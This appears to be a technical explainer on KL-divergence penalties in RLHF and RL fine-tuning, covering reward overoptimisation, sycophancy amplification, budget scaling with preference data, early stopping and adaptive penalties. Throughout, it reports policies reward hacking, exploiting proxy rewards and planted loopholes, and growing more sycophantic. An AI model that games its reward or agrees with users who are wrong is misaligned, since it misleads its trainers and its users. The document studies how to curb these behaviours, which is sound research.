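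A participant in another forum discussion, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, suspects that the penalty works mostly at the level of sentences, keeping the text fluent but hardly restraining long-term plans, so a model could write beautiful paragraphs that lead to blatant reward hacking. The divergence of a whole response does cover plans as well as wording, but making a plan certain adds only 4.6 nats if the base model would already choose it once in 100 attempts. The participant is therefore right about plans that the base model would already choose occasionally.

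This doesn't show that imitation itself is dangerous. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter, two of the same researchers, argue that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. Their concern in the theorem is RL that searches an imitator's improbable actions for high reward.

### Faults the base model already has

A base model's common faults matter too. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty multiplies the base model's odds of agreeing by the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing responses, divided by the same average over its correcting responses. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove an equivalent result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where β is the inverse of the β used here.

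Suppose the base model agrees with a false claim 60% of the time, and all responses of the same kind earn the same reward. The tilted policy then agrees this often:

| Which response earns more reward | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting, by 0.1 | 58% | 36% | 17% |
| Neither | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agreeing, by 0.1 | 62% | 80% | 92% |

At β = 1, the habit hardly changes, whichever behaviour is rewarded. Lowering β corrects the habit if the reward penalises it and makes it worse if the reward reinforces it. If the reward is the same with or without the habit, the habit remains at every β. Removing it completely would take 0.92 nats of KL divergence, which is within the budget of many runs, but a budget of 0.1 nats could reduce it only to 38%.

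Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models give higher scores to sycophantic responses. They added mistaken suggestions from the user to factual questions, generated 64 responses per question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The responses that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n made an instruction-tuned model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. The scored responses came from a model told explicitly to agree or to correct, so the score gaps could be different for responses it would write without those instructions.

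When the limit is loose (a low β), a behaviour's average score can also be a poor guide to whether training makes it more common. A few agreeing responses with very high scores may dominate the average of exp(r/β), even if agreeing responses score worse on average. A fault that becomes rarer under a tight limit can therefore become more common under a looser one.

Shapira and colleagues proposed subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above the base model's rate. In the bottom row of the table, that penalty would be 0.1 and the rate would stay at 60%. They proved that this changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they did not test it in training. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement. Its standard is the base model's rate, so a developer who wants less sycophancy needs a larger penalty.

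Even with a perfect reward, the base model still influences the fine-tuned model. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a model that should reflect how people's preferences divide. Suppose a base model recommends coffee 90% of the time and tea 10%, while people divide evenly. An accurate reward model gives both drinks the same score, so training with a KL penalty leaves the proportions at 90 to 10 for every penalty weight β. If 70% of people preferred tea, a model trained with β = 1 would still recommend coffee 79% of the time. Xiao and colleagues show that other divergences of the same general family have this problem too. They argue that early stopping does not remove it either, because the target of training is itself biased.

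One method replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, which makes the ideal policy match the reward model's preferences exactly. In a test on Llama-2-7B, the trained model's divergence from those preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57. But without a base policy the bonus would favour gibberish, so the method is restricted to responses that resemble natural language. Matching the spread of opinion makes sense for matters of taste or judgement, but not for questions with a correct answer.

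Faults from pretraining can outlast a change of fine-tuning data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports an experiment that swapped the instruction datasets of two pretrained models and compared the models on 32 cognitive biases. The researchers concluded that the biases originate mainly in pretraining and that fine-tuning only modifies them.

### Choosing a different reference

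Developers can also measure distance from a model other than the original base model. The *ARMOR* team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked, then continued with a KL penalty towards that best checkpoint. Coefficients of up to 0.1 only delayed the later decline, and a coefficient of 1 prevented both decline and improvement. Penalising distance from the original base model instead led to rapid deterioration, although *ARMOR* mentions this only in a footnote and gives no figures.

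Adding one correct response from the best checkpoint to each group of training responses did prevent the decline. Huang and colleagues argue that the penalty failed because reverse KL does little to protect less common solutions. That explanation is uncertain because their main runs used the K3 estimator in the loss, which in effect penalises forward KL. However, they saw the same pattern with a second estimator.

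A KL penalty need not preserve the reference model's wrong answers. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the distance between the fine-tuned and reference policies only over their correct answers, so it does not penalise moving away from the reference's mistakes. In a small artificial task with several correct solutions, this method preserved more of those solutions at high accuracy than forward KL, reverse KL or an entropy bonus did. The method needs a way to identify correct answers, which is easier in mathematics than in conversation.

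In DPO, the reference model also helps define the reward. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes DPO's implied reward as poorly calibrated for responses the reference model seldom produces. Some newer methods average over several reference models, and others use none.

In mathematics, keeping a model close to a weak base can do more harm than good, because an automatic check can replace much of the guidance that a reference provides. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a KL coefficient of 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but kept the policy too close to its base, and accuracy was much lower than with the paper's own method. A reference is more useful when the reward is less complete. *GUI-Libra* (2026) used rewards that could verify only some of the valid actions to train agents to operate graphical interfaces. A small KL penalty kept the agents' behaviour more varied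 and made their scores on recorded tasks a better predictor of their success on live ones.

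## How should the budget be set?

The best budget depends mainly on how reliable the reward is. For reward models trained on preferences, theory suggests that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. When an automatic check supplies the reward, many developers now omit the KL penalty. In both cases, developers have to find the number by experiment, because it depends on the base model, the reward and the training code.

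### How preference data limits the gain

Aouad and colleagues derive the link between budget and data from a simple selection problem. There is a huge pool of possible responses, whose intended rewards are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. An annotator has compared M pairs of responses, which were chosen without knowledge of the prompt or the rewards. Given the results, the policy selects one suitable response.

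The M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. They give no information about any other response, so choosing an uncompared response earns only the average reward. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best suitable response that the annotator has compared, and on average at most 2pM of the compared responses are suitable.

Let Z be the amount by which the best of them exceeds the average reward, or zero if none does. For any t > 0, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of the same exponential over all the suitable, compared responses. Each term in that sum averages e^(t²σ²/2), so the mean of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms, with Jensen's inequality, and dividing by t gives

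mean of Z ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This has the same form as the earlier bound on the gain from a KL budget, with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K. Using the best value of t and combining the two bounds gives

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

If p is 0.01, 600 comparisons give a data limit of 2.6 nats and a maximum gain of 2.3σ, while 300,000 comparisons raise these to 8.7 nats and 4.2σ. Setting the budget above the data limit does not increase the maximum gain any further.

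To show that a policy can come close to this ceiling, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, which uses all M comparisons. For large budgets and datasets, the gain is then about σ√(2 min{K, ln(p√(2M))}). Both bounds grow like the square root of ln M, but they can imply quite different budgets. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the data limit is 8.7 nats in the first formula and 2.0 in the second. Nobody knows p for real prompts either, so developers can use the theory to work out how fast K should grow with M, but not what K should be.

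Aouad and colleagues warn that a budget growing faster than ln M risks overoptimisation. However, their proof uses an ideal proxy, which gives each response its expected intended reward given the comparisons. Optimising that proxy never lowers the expected intended reward, so in their model a larger budget brings no benefit but does no harm. The harm comes from errors in real reward models, which their proof leaves out.

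### Testing the law

The test used the 70-billion-parameter gold model described earlier. The team collected 300 comparisons on each of up to 1,000 prompts, so M ran from 600 to 300,000. In each setting they trained ten proxies on different amounts of data. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, and did the same for the exponential tilt. They trained some proxies on noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the exact ones.

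The table shows how much of the variation in peak gold reward each formula explains (R²) under the exponential tilt:

| Proxy and labels | √ln M | ln M | √M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 |
| 0.6B, noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 |
| 1.7B, noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 |
| 4B, exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

For the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy with exact labels, the √ln M fit had an R² of 0.989. Results for best-of-n were similar. √M clearly fit worse, but ln M did about as well as √ln M with the smallest proxy, and slightly better when that proxy's labels were noisy. Statistical tests favoured √ln M for both larger proxies when the labels were exact. ln M and √ln M are hard to tell apart because they are almost linearly related over this range of M.

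The fits allow any intercept and slope, so they test the shape of the law but not the size of the gain it predicts. They also describe the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so the advice to let K grow like ln M still rests on the theory. The law remains untested for human preferences and for RL that changes the weights, because the preferences came from a model and both methods only reweighted responses from a fixed policy.

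If the law holds, extra data of the same kind soon brings little benefit. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises √ln M only from about 2.5 to 3.6. Raising it by the same amount again would take more than a billion comparisons. The budget should also change slowly. If K rises one-for-one with ln M, doubling the data adds only 0.7 nats to the budget.

### Stopping before the proxy can mislead

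*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, 2023) uses a geometric argument to derive an early stopping rule that provably avoids a fall in intended reward. The rule stops training once the proxy's error could be large enough to reverse the gain.

For a prompt with three possible responses, a policy is a list of three probabilities, and all such lists form a triangle. With more responses, or many decisions in a row, the triangle becomes a solid with flat faces. The average of each reward rises at a constant rate in its own direction across this solid, so we can picture the proxy and the intended reward as two arrows. Let θ be the angle between them.

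Training first moves in the proxy reward's direction. When it reaches a face, where some probability has fallen to zero, it must move along that face, at some angle φ to the proxy's direction. If θ is the angle between the proxy's direction and the intended reward's, the angle between the training path and the intended reward's direction is at most θ + φ. Every step raises the intended reward while this sum is below 90°, but a step may lower it once the sum exceeds 90°. Since the proxy's gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ, training should stop when that gain falls below sin θ times its maximum.

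Suppose training moves one unit along the proxy's arrow, then one unit along each of two faces. If both rewards rise by 1 per unit along their own arrows, the gains are:

| Part of the path | Proxy gain | Worst intended gain, θ = 20° | Worst intended gain, θ = 40° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the arrow | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| First face, at 60° | 0.50 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| Second face, at 80° | 0.17 | −0.17 | −0.50 |

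With θ = 20°, the rule stops training at the second face, and with θ = 40°, at the first. If the proxy turns out to be accurate, stopping gives up 10% of the available gain at 20° and 40% at 40°. Karwowski also derived bounds on regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) and a training method that maximises the worst-case reward when the true reward is uncertain.

The rule is hard to apply to a language model because the developer needs an upper limit on the angle θ. For a single prompt, θ weights every possible response equally, including gibberish the model would never write, so a reward model that is accurate on ordinary text could still be at a large angle to the intended reward. The correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues use is easier to estimate because it gives more weight to the responses the base model produces.

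### Looking for the peak during training

Developers can track a second measure of quality and stop when it falls. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and others split a preference dataset in half and trained a separate reward model on each part. They optimised the policy against one reward model and tested it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second.

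A held-out reward model takes little compute to run and can reveal errors specific to one model's training data, but not errors that both models learned from the same labellers, such as a preference for copied sentences.

Having people evaluate saved checkpoints avoids relying on a second reward model, but it takes many comparisons. To detect a fall in win rate from 60% to 55% by the usual statistical standards, a developer needs about 1,500 comparisons per checkpoint. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate also tends to overstate its quality slightly. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each has 600 comparisons, the top one's measured win rate will be about three points too high.

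Ackermann and colleagues tested reward-model accuracy more directly. They drew pairs of responses from the current policy, had a gold model label them, and measured how well the training reward model predicted the labels. A developer could use human labels instead, and stop training or collect new training data when the predictions become poor. Another possible warning sign is the size of the gradient, which grew as reward hacking began in their experiments. Measuring it requires no labels, but it could miss wrong answers in flat regions, where the gradient is small.

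### Finding the best n

With best-of-n, a developer can estimate the whole curve from a single pool of responses. Suppose the pool contains N responses to a prompt, sorted by proxy score. If we draw n of them at random, the chance that the response in position i from the bottom has the highest score is

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each response's intended reward by this chance gives the expected result for that n. Aouad and colleagues used an estimator of this kind with 8,192 responses per prompt. Across their 128 test prompts, it required over a million gold scores, so a developer relying on human judgement would need a much smaller pool.

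The next example shows where a peak can lie. Let a response's quality equal the fraction of base-model responses that score below it on the proxy, except that the top-scoring 1% are exploits worth nothing:

| n | KL (nats) | Average quality | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.49 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 3% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.81 (peak) | 10% |
| 30 | 2.43 | 0.71 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.36 | 63% |

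In this example, the best n is roughly one divided by the square root of the exploits' base frequency. If exploits made up only one response in 10,000, the best n would be about 100. At the peak in the table, nearly a tenth of the answers are exploits, but the improvement in the other answers outweighs them. A developer who considers an exploit harmful, not just worthless, should choose a smaller n.

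Because n must be a whole number, it gives only coarse control at small budgets. Soft best-of-n, which Verdun and others described in 2025, picks one of the n responses at random with probability proportional to exp(score/temperature). Developers can adjust the temperature continuously to move towards the peak.

### Penalties that adjust during training

A developer who has chosen a KL budget K for an RL run still has to find the β that produces it. Ziegler and colleagues' controller, mentioned earlier, does this during training. After each batch, it compares the measured divergence D with the target and updates

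β ← β (1 + 0.1 × clip[(D − K)/K, −0.2, 0.2]).

The clip function limits each adjustment to 2%, so doubling β takes at least 35 batches. This is fast enough to correct for random seeds or a poorly chosen starting value, but it may be too slow to stop a sudden exploit. In Deng and colleagues' mathematics runs, ordinary RL was exploiting the planted loophole almost fully within about 50 steps. With one adjustment per step, this controller could have multiplied β by at most 2.7 in that time.

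Other methods vary the penalty from one response to another. In image generation, He and colleagues penalise only the images that the proxy rates much higher than two other reward models do. They also reset the reference policy whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after a fixed number of steps if it doesn't.

They tested this on two tasks, rendering text legibly and following complex descriptions. The table also gives scores from HPSv3, a model of human taste in images that played no part in training:

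| Method | Text task | HPSv3 | Description task | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| β = 0.01 for all images | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Selective, β = 0.04, with resets | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| The same, plus a bonus for variety | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

With the selective penalty, the model scored about as well on the tasks as it did with no penalty, and it kept more of its image quality. It still lost some quality on the description task, where even the full method's HPSv3 score ended below the base model's. The small uniform penalty produced better-looking images that followed the descriptions less accurately, so the choice between the two penalties depends on whether the developer values image quality or accuracy more.

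A tight uniform penalty also limited how well the model generalized beyond its training examples. Models trained on images of one to nine objects had to draw ten. The base model succeeded 1% of the time. Training with β = 0.04 for all images raised this to 9%, compared with 27% at β = 0.01, 28% with no penalty and 38% with the full method.

Ma and colleagues have the base model correct the policy's responses, and they discard any correction that earns less reward than the original response. The strength of the constraint therefore depends on how often the corrections help. As the policy improves, fewer of them do, and the constraint weakens.

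This method works well when the reward comes from running a program's tests. But when the reward is a learned proxy, a response that exploits the proxy gets a misleadingly high score. A correction that removes the exploit would probably score lower, so the method would discard it. The constraint may therefore not apply where the developer most needs it, although it can still correct incoherent text that scores badly.

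### Learned rewards and automatic checks

Many open recipes for training reasoning models now leave out the KL penalty, as DAPO does. Lambert lists Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero, Skywork OR-1 and RAGEN as other examples, and Ackermann and colleagues add GLM-4.5 and Olmo. Kimi's developers kept the penalty to stabilise training, and DeepSeek-R1's developers kept it with a coefficient of only 0.001.

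Lambert gives two reasons for the change. Training runs for reasoning are longer than those for human preferences, so the policy has more time to move away from its base, and the rewards are harder to overoptimise. A fixed penalty would limit useful exploration while protecting against a smaller risk.

Other parts of these recipes still limit what training can do. Many developers keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, because a problem it always or never solves provides no signal. Making a correct answer certain requires 1.6 nats of KL divergence at a success rate of 20%, and 0.2 nats at 80%. This selection therefore keeps the necessary changes small, although the policy may also change in ways the task does not require.

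Update budgets also differ by training method. Lambert notes that instruction tuning usually makes one or two passes through its data, while RL with verifiable rewards may make hundreds or thousands of passes over a small set of problems. In RL the model writes new responses on every pass, so a problem can stay useful for training until the model solves it reliably. DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and developers got good results with it only after they found suitable data and switched to surprisingly low learning rates.

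The case for a KL limit is stronger when the reward is learned, because the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses move away from those in its training data. When Ackermann and colleagues trained models on school mathematics, a KL penalty lowered the smallest model's accuracy if fixed rules supplied the reward, but raised it if the reward came from a small language model.

A rule-based reward can still be an imperfect proxy. In the same experiments, the reward had one part for correct answers and another for correct formatting. Without regularisation, the policy concentrated too much on formatting, which was easier to learn, and its answers were less accurate than with gradient regularisation. A developer who adds a formatting reward to an exact check should therefore monitor accuracy separately.

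### Why a setting may not transfer

The same β can have very different effects in two training programs because they may scale rewards differently. GRPO usually subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. In a large group where half the answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the gap between right and wrong becomes 2. If only 1% are correct, the gap becomes about 10.

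If a recipe divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of responses, the effective strength of the KL penalty varies by prompt. A β of 0.04 acts like 0.02 on a prompt where the standard deviation is 0.5 and like 0.004 where it is 0.1, and both values change as the policy improves. Copying β from a recipe with this division into one without it therefore changes the strength of the penalty. With a learned reward, the responses in a group may also have almost identical scores, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies meaningless differences. He et al. found that removing the division reduced reward hacking.

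A KL budget avoids the problem of reward scale, but a safe budget K still depends on the optimiser, the proxy and, if the limit is per token, the length of the responses. For example, a limit suited to best-of-n is usually too tight for RL.

The right setting can change even within one project. Ackermann and colleagues searched for a new penalty strength at each model size. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the whole process, from supervised training to the reward model and RL, with different random seeds, and retuned the RL settings each time. The resulting reward models differed in accuracy, and gradient regularisation had its clearest advantage over the KL penalty when the reward model was weak. Lambert likewise notes that the best β for DPO depends on the model and the data.

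For a new set-up, a developer can first try a few short runs at different values of β and measure each policy's divergence from the original base model. Plotting an independent measure of quality against that divergence shows roughly where improvement slows or reverses. If several settings score about equally well, the one with the lowest divergence is usually the safest choice. The final run still needs its own checks, because the policy may train long enough to learn exploits that did not appear in the short runs.
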